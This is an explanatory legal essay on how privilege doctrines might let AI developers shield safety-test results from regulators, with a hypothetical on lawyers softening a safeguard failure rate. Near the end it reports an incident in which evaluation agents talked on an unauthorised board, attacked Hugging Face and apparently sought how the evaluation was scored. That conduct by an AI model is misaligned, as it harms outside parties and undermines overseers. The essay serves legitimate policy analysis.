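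In December 2025, the Kentucky court applied this reasoning to two documents about one accident. Marietta Jones had broken her hip in 2022 when she fell on her way to the bathroom at a Paducah hospital. She was confused at the time and remembered nothing, and her medical record did not explain where or how she had fallen. The hospital had an 8-page incident report from the day of the fall and a 40-page root cause analysis. The trial judge ordered the hospital to hand over the incident report and the factual parts of the analysis.

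Justice Bisig (2025), in *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen*, upheld the order for the first document but not the second. State regulations required hospitals to have procedures for tracking incidents, and this hospital's policy told nurses to complete a report before the end of the shift. Together, these requirements were enough to make the incident report a required record, although the regulations did not mention falls or prescribe the form. Sending the report to the hospital's patient safety organisation as well did not change that status.

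The statute protected the whole analysis, including the facts in it. Bisig reasoned that the statute refers to whole "reports" and "analyses" and has no exception for an opponent who needs the facts inside them. Jones could look for the same facts through written questions, depositions and other documents. In *Kellogg Brown & Root*, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit said Barko could still obtain some factual passages of an investigator's report if he showed enough need. A hospital patient does not have that option. If the 40 pages record that a bed alarm was switched off and the 8 pages do not, Jones has to think to ask about the alarm.

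The hospital could not easily have relied on ordinary legal privilege instead. *Trap for the Unwary* (Stein, 2016) describes another Kentucky ruling that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered records compiled by a hospital's risk-management specialist.

### Florida and the federal courts

Florida has a much broader rule, a constitutional amendment known as Amendment 7, which gives patients access to "any records made or received in the course of business" about an adverse medical incident. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital*, a malpractice plaintiff asked for such records. According to Katten's *Florida Supreme Court Rules That Hospital Adverse Medical Incidents*, the hospital had filed the reports that Florida's statutes required, and it gave the plaintiff two reports about her own case that it had not yet sent to its patient safety organisation. It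 withheld other documents, mostly incident reports, because it had already sent them to that organisation.

In January 2017 the Florida Supreme Court ruled against the hospital. According to Justia's *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc* (2017), the court held that Congress never meant the Act to protect documents that Amendment 7 required hospitals to produce, and that a hospital could not shield them by its "unilateral decision of where to place the documents". Holland & Knight (2017), a law firm, complains that the court "sidestepped the Supremacy Clause", the constitutional rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October.

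In both *Tibbs* and *Charles*, the court refused to let a hospital hide records by choosing which database to keep them in. But Kentucky's regulation required hospitals to create a particular kind of record, while Amendment 7 gives access to nearly every record a hospital happens to make of a mistake. If a right of access is enough to defeat the federal privilege, any state can cancel most of that privilege by passing a broad disclosure law. Congress probably did not intend that, since it made the privilege apply "notwithstanding any other provision of Federal, State, or local law". The Kentucky approach fits both statutes better.

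Federal judges have moved closer to the hospitals' position. Tara Loux, a surgeon, sued the Florida hospital group BayCare for discrimination after it dismissed her over surgical errors. She wanted its files on other doctors who had made errors and kept their jobs. The trial judge ordered BayCare to produce them because it also used the files for internal discipline and quality control. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta, held in *In re BayCare Medical Group, Inc* (Judge Brasher, 2024) that the statute contains no "sole purpose" requirement. HHS's 2016 guidance used the word "solely" in a table, but guidance is not law, and the department's formal rule lets a hospital use protected material internally for any purpose.

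BayCare had also followed the practice HHS recommended. It wrote its state reports on the state's own website and stored its copies outside the protected database. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital’s Patient Safety Data* (2024) reported that the trial judge then read the disputed files privately and upheld the privilege. The result follows from the law's text, but it was hard on Loux because a hospital can use these files when it decides whom to dismiss, while a dismissed doctor cannot use them to show that the hospital treated other doctors more leniently.

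Whether a hospital must disclose its report on a simple accident can depend on the state. In 2023 a Florida appeals court protected a hospital's report about a visitor who had slipped and fallen (Bloomberg Law's *Florida Hospital's Slip & Fall Report Protected From Discovery* (2023)). Jones, who fell in Kentucky, got her incident report because a state regulation required it.

### Did hospitals report more?

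Congress expected that staff would report more mistakes if nobody could use the reports against them. The evidence for this is thin. The health department's inspector general reported in 2019 that 59 percent of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Of those, 80 percent said its feedback had helped prevent later mistakes. The 80 percent figure is based on the hospitals' own opinions, and hospitals that found the arrangement useless would tend to leave it.

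Participation is also an imperfect measure of the privilege's effect, because the Affordable Care Act of 2010 gave larger hospitals another reason to take part by tying some insurance contracts to patient safety work. Fear of legal consequences may not be the main obstacle to reporting. In a separate study published in 2012, the inspector general compared hospitals' incident reports with a review of the charts of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. The hospitals' systems had recorded only about 14 percent of the harm that reviewers found. Staff often had not realised that an event should be reported, and a stronger privilege would not fix that.

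The best test would repeat the chart review in hospitals with and without the protection, count how many known injuries reached the reporting system in each, and check whether injuries then fell. The secrecy of the reports makes this harder, because outside researchers mostly see data without the providers' identities. Until someone runs such a test, the Act is good evidence that a legislature can separate required records from private analysis, but weaker evidence that the privacy makes anyone safer.

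### Bank examiners and privileged documents

A hospital's regulator generally cannot see protected analysis. Bank regulators can see much more, because their examiners inspect banks continually and routinely ask for confidential papers, some of which contain legal advice. A bank that handed over such advice risked losing the privilege against its customers and shareholders too.

In 2006, Congress provided in 12 U.S.C. 1828(x) that a person who submits information to a federal banking agency, a state bank supervisor or a foreign banking authority in the course of supervision does not waive any privilege against other people. Suppose a bank's lawyers write that its overdraft fees are probably illegal, and the bank gives the memo to its examiner. The examiner can act on the memo, but a customer who sues over the fees cannot argue that the bank waived the privilege by sharing it.

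The bank statute preserves whatever protection a document already had but adds none. The customer can still obtain a memo that was never privileged, as well as the underlying facts about the fees. The Patient Safety Act, by contrast, protects documents that would otherwise be available.

It also does not oblige the bank to hand over the memo. A rule that disclosure does not waive privilege makes cooperation less risky, but a bank that would rather keep its lawyers' advice from the examiner can still claim privilege, unless some other law overrides it. The IRS had a broad statutory power to demand records from Upjohn, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that the power was still subject to privilege.

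Bank regulators say their powers go further. Since at least 1991, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has maintained that its right to examine all of a bank's affairs covers privileged material. Many banking lawyers disagree, and Section 1828(x) does not settle the question. Courts have hardly tested the claim, since few banks want a public fight with an agency that examines them every year.

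The difference became a problem for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010 without adding it to the list in section 1828(x). In January 2012 the Bureau told the companies it supervised that it could require them to produce privileged documents. It said that complying would not waive privilege, because a compelled disclosure is not voluntary. No court had endorsed that theory for the Bureau, so companies that complied risked losing their privilege. Congress added the Bureau to the list that December.

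### Why courts reject selective waiver

Without a statute like this one, a company that shows a privileged document to a regulator usually loses the privilege against everyone. The main exception comes from *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978). Diversified had hired a law firm to investigate whether it had paid bribes to other companies' employees, and gave the firm's report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in response to a subpoena. A company suing Diversified over alleged bribes to its own staff then sought the report. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court in St Louis, held that Diversified had waived the privilege only for the SEC. The court feared that companies would otherwise stop hiring outside lawyers to investigate them.

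Nearly every other federal appeals court to consider selective waiver has rejected it. They argue mainly that the privilege exists to encourage candour with lawyers, whereas selective waiver encourages candour with the government. They also think it unfair for a company to choose which of its opponents may read a document.

A case involving the telephone company Qwest directly tested the *Diversified* prediction. During federal investigations that began in 2002, Qwest gave the Justice Department and the SEC more than 220,000 pages of privileged documents under written confidentiality agreements, and withheld another 390,000. Shareholders sued and asked for the documents the agencies had received. In 2006 the Tenth Circuit, in Denver, ordered Qwest to produce them. The court observed that Qwest had cooperated on a huge scale even though no rule in that circuit promised it selective waiver.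 The agreements also left the agencies considerable freedom to use and share the documents.

*In re Pacific Pictures* (2012) held that, in the Ninth Circuit, someone who voluntarily gives privileged papers to the government also waives the privilege against other parties. Marc Toberoff, a lawyer for the heirs of Superman's creators, said that a former colleague had stolen privileged papers and sent them to DC Comics, the heirs' opponent. He asked federal prosecutors to investigate, and gave them the papers under a grand jury subpoena and a letter promising limited confidentiality. DC Comics argued that this waived the privilege, and the court agreed. It treated the disclosure as voluntary despite the subpoena, because Toberoff had invited the investigation and never objected. The court also declined to create a general protection for disclosures to the government, which Congress had chosen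 not to enact.

The best argument for selective waiver came from Judge Danny Boggs, who dissented when the Sixth Circuit rejected it in 2002 in a case about the hospital chain Columbia/HCA. Boggs thought companies were often choosing between showing a document to the government alone and showing it to nobody. If so, private plaintiffs lose nothing when the government sees it, and the public benefits from a better-informed regulator. His argument holds for a company that would otherwise refuse to share the document. But Qwest did not refuse, and its shareholders would have lost access to 220,000 pages if the court had followed Boggs. A legislature deciding whether to enact selective waiver has to guess which kind of company is more common.

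The committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence considered a general selective-waiver rule in 2006 but dropped it from its proposal. Many lawyers' groups opposed the rule, although it would have protected their clients' documents. They feared that once disclosure became safe, agencies would demand it every time.

### The Justice Department asks for facts

Their fear came from experience with federal prosecutors. In 1999 the Justice Department told its prosecutors that they could consider a company's willingness to waive privilege when deciding whether to charge it. A 2003 memo gave that guidance more force. An indictment can destroy a company before any trial, as happened to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, so companies felt they had to agree when prosecutors requested a waiver. In December 2006 the department began to require senior approval for such requests.

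The Justice Department abandoned the approach in August 2008. Under the policy adopted then, and since revised in other respects, a company earns credit for disclosing the relevant facts, and prosecutors should not ask it to waive privilege. Those facts include how and when the misconduct happened, who approved it and who carried it out. If a company's lawyers interview 40 employees, the company need not hand over the lawyers' notes, but to earn full credit it has to disclose the relevant facts from the interviews, unless prosecutors already have them. It must also produce ordinary business records and emails. The usual exceptions to privilege, for reliance on a lawyer's advice and for crime or fraud, still apply.

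The policy follows the distinction in *Upjohn* between facts and communications, but leaves the company's lawyers to apply it. They decide which of the 40 interviews matter, which facts are relevant and how to phrase them. Justice Jackson had raised this problem in *Hickman*. A prosecutor who receives a polished presentation may never learn that one employee gave a different account. In 2019 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, criticised the government for in effect outsourcing its investigation of interest-rate manipulation at Deutsche Bank to the bank and its law firm.

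Prosecutors have some protection against selective disclosure because they can subpoena emails, question employees directly and withdraw credit from a company that hid something. These checks work best when the investigator already knows enough to notice an omission. A regulator without test logs or its own engineers would be much less able to check an AI developer's account of a failed safeguard.

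Companies also risk losing protection if they share too much with the government. Lawyers for the cable manufacturer General Cable gave the SEC "oral downloads", or spoken summaries, of what 12 witnesses had told them. In *SEC v. Herrera* (2017), a magistrate judge in Miami saw little difference between reading out the notes and handing them over, and held that the law firm had waived work-product protection for its notes and memos of those interviews. A careful lawyer will therefore give the government a more general account, with less of the witnesses' own language, which makes the selection problem worse.

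### Who reads the material and who separates it

The three arrangements send the same information to quite different people:

| Arrangement | What the government sees | What private litigants lose | A document that mixes facts and analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient Safety Act | The required records, but generally not the protected analysis | The whole analysis, even if they need the facts in it | Stays secret in full, unless the hospital failed to keep its required records |
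| Bank statute | Whatever the bank submits, including legal advice | The argument that submission waived privilege | The examiner can read all of it; ordinary privilege law decides what others get |
| Justice Department policy | Facts that the company's lawyers report, and ordinary business records | Nothing directly, and they may gain material if the company says too much | The company's lawyers extract the facts |

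An AI developer's engineers might write a report that records that a safeguard failed in 15 of 100 tests, explains why they think it failed, and ends with a lawyer's estimate of the risk of being sued. Under the hospital model, a statute would require a separate record of the 15 failures, which the regulator and an injured person could both obtain. The engineers' explanation would stay private, even from the regulator. Under the bank model, if the developer handed over the report, the regulator could read all three parts, and an injured person could still seek the failure count and perhaps the explanation. Under the Justice Department's model, the regulator would learn about the failures in words the lawyer chose.

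The bank model helps a regulator mainly when the developer cooperates, because a non-waiver clause alone gives the regulator no right to the report. The hospital model does not depend on cooperation for the required facts. Its weakness is that hospitals know which document an opponent can read and can put less in it. Jones's hospital wrote 8 pages for the file she could obtain and 40 for the one she could not, and a developer would have the same incentive to keep its required record short. A statute can limit this by listing what the record must contain: the number of tests, the number of failures, the model version, the settings and the date on which somebody first recorded the result.

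The two designs could also work together, since one governs what a company must record and the other governs what happens when it volunteers more. The developer would put the required record in an open file before any lawyer edited it. It could then show the regulator its lawyers' analysis without giving that analysis to everyone who might sue. If an engineer put the failure count and the legal estimate in the same paragraph, the developer would still have to enter the count in the open file, so no judge would need to extract it from that paragraph.

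## American AI safety laws and privileged testing

Kentucky's hospitals have to keep an incident report that an injured patient can obtain, even if they analyse the accident in private. American AI laws contain no close equivalent to this requirement. California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models, which they define as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each makes large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments, but none expressly makes them keep the test results behind the summaries. Colorado's law instead covers automated decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing.

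### What developers have to write

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, from the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Parts of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, take effect the same day.

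Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that results from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

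Before releasing a new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. It sends state officials confidential summaries, normally every three months, about the risks of using its models internally.

| | California | New York | Illinois | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |
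| Publish | Framework, summaries of assessments and results | The same, with the framework "in detail" | The same as California, plus a redacted audit report and a summary of it | Mainly notices to consumers |
| Submit or share | Internal-use summaries; incident reports within 15 days | Internal-use summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | The same as New York, plus the redacted audit report | Documentation for businesses that use the system |
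| Keep | Redacted information for 5 years | The same | The same; the full audit report for 5 years beyond the model's deployment | Compliance records for at least 3 years |
| Allowed redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | The same | The same | Trade secrets and legally protected information |
| Privilege and waiver | No mention of either | No mention of either | No mention of either | The documentation rules name neither |
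| Penalty for false statements | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Violations are deceptive trade practices |

In its findings, the California Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". But the law does not standardise how developers report test results. A developer does not have to state how many tests it ran, how many the model failed or which version it tested. Illinois requires the summaries to be machine-readable, which makes them easier to search but does not determine what they contain.

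A bad test result is generally not a reportable incident, because a critical safety incident generally requires death, bodily injury or actual catastrophic harm. No such harm is required if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour. The state can therefore learn of most failed tests only through the developer's own summaries.

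Legislators considered stronger rules, including a 2025 version of SB 53 that would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. According to a later California Legislature bill analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and replaced public disclosure of internal-use assessments with confidential summaries.

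New York repealed a rule that bears more directly on privilege. The version of the RAISE Act that its governor signed in December 2025 required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the testing, and to keep those records for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years. The amendment replaced that version with one that has no such duty. The records would have been much like Kentucky's incident reports, because a developer could not easily have claimed that a record required by statute existed only for its lawyers.

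### Redactions and omissions

Privilege is not among the permitted grounds for redacting a published document. A developer might argue that it falls under another ground, compliance with other laws, but this argument is weak. Privilege is a right to withhold communications that the client can waive, so a developer would not break the law by publishing its own lawyer's advice.

The three laws do not override privilege either, and each preserves rights under existing law. Since even the IRS's power to demand records did not override privilege in *Upjohn*, a general duty to publish summaries probably would not.

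Developers may rarely need to test this, because they can leave a finding out instead of redacting it. A developer that redacts a passage must describe what it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the removed text for five years. Neither duty applies if its lawyers leave the finding out of the summary before publication. Lawyers who want to keep a number private therefore have good reason to write something vague rather than include the number and redact it.

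None of the three laws has a clause on waiver. They exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests, but the exemption does not make these documents privileged, and a plaintiff could still seek them from the developer in a lawsuit. Because most courts reject selective waiver, a developer that attached its lawyers' analysis to a submission could lose the privilege against everyone. A careful lawyer would keep legal advice out of the submission. That does no harm, but she might also leave out the engineers' explanation if it was in the same memo.

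### Statements that are true but misleading

All three states prohibit a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. A summary can be misleading without containing a false sentence. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

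The prohibition does not apply to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer might say that its lawyers had reviewed the summary and thought it fair. But that defence would normally waive privilege, so the developer would have to reveal what the lawyers knew and what they changed. It could avoid this by having an executive testify that the summary seemed accurate to her, without mentioning the lawyers. As with the edited slides at Instagram, the executive would be more believable if she had never seen the worst figures. The attorney general could reply that the company acted unreasonably in keeping those figures from her.

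But the attorney general would first have to learn that the figures existed. California and Illinois protect employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general. Amendments to SB 53 removed contractors from this protection, which leaves out the person most likely to hold a privileged test result, an outside tester hired by the developer's law firm. Neither state's AI law addresses whether an employee may hand over a privileged memo, though *Upjohn* suggests that privilege would not cover the test result itself.

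### Audits in Illinois

From 2028, an Illinois law will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with its rules on frameworks, summaries and statements about risk. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law as the first in America to require such audits. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but payment cannot depend on the audit's result.

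The developer must give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. Because the audit covers the prohibition on misleading statements, an auditor could reasonably ask for the test log behind a summary. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. This protects trade secrets, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to compare a long log with a published figure.

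The law does not state whether "all materials" includes privileged ones. By analogy with *Upjohn*, a developer could probably withhold its lawyers' advice, but not the log. If it showed the auditor the advice, it would risk losing attorney-client privilege, but under *Deloitte* it might not lose work-product protection.

Illinois privilege law may help the state. The attorney general would probably sue in state court. The Illinois Supreme Court kept the control-group test in *Consolidation Coal v. Bucyrus-Erie* (1982), a year after the U.S. Supreme Court rejected it for federal courts in *Upjohn*. Under that test, a junior engineer's memo to the company's lawyer is much less likely to be privileged than in federal court.

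The law is weakest in its handling of the finished audit report. The developer receives the report, redacts it, publishes the redacted version and sends that version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If those officials ask for access to the report, the developer may still redact it. Another section exempts unredacted audit reports in the officials' possession from public-records requests, so the Illinois General Assembly apparently expected them to obtain some by other means, but it did not give them a direct right to the full report. California's *SB 1047*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given that state's attorney general access to the unredacted report on request.

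The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), introduced in July, would go further than the Illinois law. An outside verifier would check whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether its statements to the public and to officials were inconsistent with the verifier's findings. The attorney general could inspect the full report. Like the Illinois law, the bill does not mention privilege.

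A Latham & Watkins client alert advises developers to start preparing access rules for auditors and to design internal controls that will "withstand an auditor's scrutiny". The alert does not discuss privilege, but a developer could commission a private practice audit through its lawyers. It might then fix real problems before the actual audit, or only learn which records to describe more carefully.

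### The clause Colorado repealed

Colorado's earlier AI law did mention privilege. It would have let the attorney general demand developers' documentation and the impact assessments of businesses that used high-risk AI systems. As amended by the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004*, the law provided that handing over these documents did not waive attorney-client privilege or work-product protection for anything in them. The banking statute has a similar rule.

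The clause never took effect because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on 14 May 2026, weeks before the old one was due to start (Morrison Foerster, 2026). A legal challenge by the developer x.AI could delay the new law beyond January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers systems that materially influence decisions about a person's education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public services. A developer must give each business that uses such a system a description of the system's intended uses, known harmful uses, training data and known limitations. The developer must also keep version identifiers, lists of changes and other compliance records for at least three years.

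The developer may withhold trade secrets and "information protected from disclosure by state or federal law", which probably includes privileged material. If it withholds information the business needs to meet its duties to consumers, it must tell the business. The three frontier laws lack this requirement; they require an explanation for a redaction but not for an omission. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* notes that only the attorney general can enforce the Colorado law.

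### Red-teaming through a law firm

In red-teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave. Some law firms advise developers to commission this work through counsel so that they can later claim privilege over the results. The firms benefit from this advice because it brings them work and control over the testers. The advice shows that privileged testing is available, but not how many developers use it or whether any of them hide results.

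No court appears to have decided whether such testing is privileged. The data breach cases suggest that a developer would often lose, as Premera did over its routine audits and Capital One did over its investigator's report. A developer that commits in its published framework to testing before every release would struggle to show that it ran a test because of a lawsuit, since it would have had to run the test anyway.

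The privilege claim would be stronger if counsel needed an answer to a specific legal question, such as whether a model's outputs infringe a particular author's copyright. It would also be stronger under the significant-purpose test than under the Ninth Circuit's primary-purpose test.

Privileged red-teaming is useful if it leads a developer to look for problems it would otherwise avoid. A private first round can also find faults early, when they are easy to fix. But privileged testing becomes harmful if the developer uses the private results to design an easier official test. Suppose the private testers break a safeguard only in long conversations, and the official test then uses only single questions. The published result would be accurate, but the earlier test might stay secret.

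### Rulings on developers' own records

The closest rulings on AI developers' records come from copyright disputes. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued Meta over its use of their books to train its models. In September 2025, the court denied privilege for compliance entries written by a non-lawyer. Much of a developer's safety record probably consists of similar entries, in which an engineer or manager notes that the team has completed a required check. The order suggests that a legal or compliance purpose will not always make such a note privileged, but it was a discovery ruling and did not concern safety tests.

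The dispute over OpenAI's deleted book datasets is more relevant to public explanations. Authors suing the company in New York wanted to know why it had deleted two collections of books. OpenAI first said it was because it no longer used them, and later claimed that its reasons were privileged. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce internal communications about the deletion. She held that a company cannot give a reason and then call it privileged to avoid questions about it. OpenAI said it would appeal.

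By analogy, a developer that publicly explained why it had dropped a safety test might have to reveal the discussions behind that decision. But not all courts treat public statements this way. Williams found that Meta did not waive privilege by publicly denying that it hid research.

Two proceedings that followed an incident in July 2026 could force a court to decide which safety evaluation records are privileged, but neither appears to have produced such a decision by early December. In the incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic and had reportedly asked for documents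 on safety incidents and safeguards.

### Twelve failures in 200 tests

A hypothetical example shows how a test result could change before it reaches the public. A large developer in California plans to release a model with a safeguard against helping people make biological weapons. Its engineers try to defeat the safeguard 200 times, using 160 single questions and 40 long conversations. The safeguard fails 12 times, a rate of 6 percent. All 12 failures occur in the long conversations, where the rate is 30 percent.

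The raw log records each prompt, each answer and the model version. SB 53 does not require the developer to publish, submit or keep it. In a lawsuit, an opponent could normally obtain it as an ordinary business record. If counsel had ordered the test because of an expected lawsuit, the developer could claim that the log was fact work product. The opponent would then have to show substantial need, which should be possible because she could not repeat the test without access to the same version of the model.

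Some of the information in the log can be lost when a reviewer grades the answers. If the reviewer decides that 4 of the 12 harmful answers were only "partial" failures, the result becomes 8 in 200, or 4 percent. The reviewer may be right, but nobody can check without the answers. The developer might also delete the log on its normal schedule if it does not yet expect a lawsuit or an investigation.

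In her memo, the engineer explains that a determined user would hold several long conversations, and that one who held five would have about an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent. She recommends delaying the release. If she sends the memo to the head of safety, it is probably not privileged. If she writes it for counsel, who needs it to give legal advice, it may be privileged, but she could still have to testify about the 12 failures.

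The developer does not have to send the memo to the state. The engineer could report the problem herself if she had reasonable cause to believe that it posed a specific and substantial danger to the public. If counsel had asked her to call instead of writing, the log would still show 12 failures, but there might be no record of why the 6 percent figure understated the risk, or of anyone wanting to wait.

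**Counsel's analysis** covers the risk of being sued and what the published report must contain. The developer can withhold it from the public, state officials and most opponents, unless the developer relies on the advice as a defence or the crime-fraud exception applies. Withholding it does little harm if the executive who approves the release also reads the engineer's memo. If she reads only counsel's analysis, she may learn that the failure rate was 6 percent but not learn about the long conversations.

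The engineer writes in the first draft that the safeguard "failed in 12 of 200 tests, all of them among the 40 long conversations". In the **edited draft**, counsel changes this to "was effective in 94 percent of tests", which is correct but omits that all the failures were in long conversations. Counsel's comments may be privileged. Comparing the drafts, as in the Meta litigation, would reveal the change, but SB 53 does not require the developer to keep the first one.

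More drastically, counsel may be able to persuade the team to treat the long conversations as exploratory research outside the developer's own framework. The law requires summaries of assessments that the developer carries out under that framework, so the developer could argue that it need not summarise the conversations. The official result would then be no failures in 160 tests.

The developer must publish a summary by the time it releases the model. The summary might read, "Testing found the safeguard effective in the large majority of cases, and we judge the remaining risk acceptable under our framework." Nothing in this sentence is false, but a reader cannot recover the 12 failures or the 30 percent rate from it.

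It is harder to say whether the summary is unlawfully misleading. The attorney general could argue that the developer knew how a real attacker would behave and described only the average. The developer could answer that the law requires a summary, that every summary leaves something out, and that it made its judgment in good faith. The attorney general has the better argument if the engineer's warning reached the people who approved the wording, but would need the log, the memo or the engineer's testimony to prove that it did.

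From 2028, an auditor in Illinois could ask to see the log and might notice the pattern. If the auditor's report included the 30 percent rate, the developer could redact it only on one of the permitted grounds. Public safety would be a plausible ground, since attackers could learn from the figure which method works. This would justify withholding the figure from the public, but hardly from the attorney general.

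### What METR's reviews added

Two reviews by METR, an independent evaluation organisation, show how much an outsider with access can add to a developer's account. In the first, in August 2026, METR examined the attack on Hugging Face. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It also examined the agents' reasoning and concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

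An incident report under SB 53 has to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of the incident and whether it involved internal use. A developer could comply without giving either number or discussing the agents' motives. The developer might not have had to report this event at all, because the law's definition of a reportable incident depends on injury, catastrophic harm or a model's deception of its own developer.

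In the second review, in October, METR examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A summary that gave only the conclusion would omit this disagreement, which matters because a low risk that depends on limited capabilities may not stay low as the models improve.

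METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is good evidence that withheld material can change an expert's view of a safety report, but not that privilege caused the omissions. METR did not attribute them to lawyers, and developers have other reasons to withhold examples, such as security.

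METR is a private organisation and cannot compel a developer to show it anything. An Illinois auditor will have a legal right of access but a narrower task, because the law requires the auditor to check compliance, not to judge independently how dangerous a model is.

No public evidence directly shows lawyers removing a finding from a safety document that an American AI law requires. Only California's law was in force for most of 2026, so there have been few such documents to examine. The lack of evidence is also only mildly reassuring because a reader of a vague summary cannot tell whether a lawyer removed a number, an engineer left it out as unimportant, or a security team withheld it to keep it from attackers.

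## The EU AI Act and company lawyers

If the engineer in that example had written her memo about the 12 failures for the developer's in-house lawyer, a federal court in Washington might well let the developer withhold it. The D.C. Circuit treats in-house lawyers like any other lawyers and requires only that legal advice be one significant purpose of the memo. The European Commission could probably read the same memo. The Commission enforces the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, the broad models behind products such as chatbots. Legal professional privilege, the European version of attorney-client privilege, does not cover communications with in-house lawyers in Commission investigations. That rule comes from competition cases, and no court appears to have applied it to the AI Act.

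### Independent lawyers and the rights of defence

In 1979 the Commission was investigating AM&S Europe, a metals company based in Britain, under the competition rules. The company claimed privilege over some documents but offered to describe them and show inspectors parts of them. The Commission insisted on reading them in full. The regulation that gave the Commission its powers did not mention lawyers' advice, so the French government argued that the Commission could see everything.

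The European Court of Justice's *AM & S Europe Limited v Commission of the European Communities* (1982) rejected that argument. The Court found that the laws of all the member states protected written communications between lawyer and client on two conditions. The communication must be made for the purpose of exercising the client's rights of defence, and the lawyer must be independent, meaning not employed by the client. The Court read both conditions into the regulation. It also limited the protection to lawyers entitled to practise in a member state, which on its face excludes an American law firm whose lawyers have no European qualification.

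The first condition covers everything written after the Commission opens a procedure, as well as earlier communications related to the same subject. Most of AM&S's papers concerned legal opinions from 1972 and 1973, when Britain was joining the European Community and the company wanted to avoid a conflict over competition law. The Court protected them although the investigation came years later. By analogy, the condition could cover advice on complying with the AI Act that an outside lawyer gives before a model's release.

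A company that claims privilege must show that a document meets the conditions, but it need not reveal the contents. If the Commission is not satisfied, it can order the company to produce the document and fine it for refusing. The company can then challenge the order in court and ask the judges to suspend it in the meantime. AM&S submitted its documents to the Court in a sealed envelope, much as an American company would for in camera review.

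### Why Akzo's in-house lawyer did not count

In February 2003 Commission inspectors searched the offices of Akcros Chemicals near Manchester and copied two emails between its general manager and Mr S., who worked in the legal department of the parent group, Akzo Nobel. Mr S. belonged to the Netherlands Bar, and his contract required Akzo to respect his professional independence. The European Court of Justice held in *Akzo v. European Commission* (2010) that privilege did not cover the emails.

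The Court reasoned that an in-house lawyer, as an employee, cannot "ignore the commercial strategies pursued by his employer", whatever his contract promises. It said he depends on the company for his living and is less able than an outside lawyer to resolve conflicts between his professional duties and the company's aims. Mr S. was also Akzo's competition law coordinator, so he could influence its commercial policy. Akzo argued that national laws had moved towards protecting in-house lawyers since 1982, but the Court found no predominant trend among the 27 member states.

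According to the Commission, one email only asked for comments on a draft letter, and the other only changed its wording. The ruling is therefore directly relevant to drafting directed by lawyers. If it applies to AI, the Commission can ask to see a comment in which an in-house lawyer changes "failed in 12 of 200 tests" to "was effective in 94 percent of tests." In the Meta litigation, the states needed a ruling during the trial to obtain such comments.

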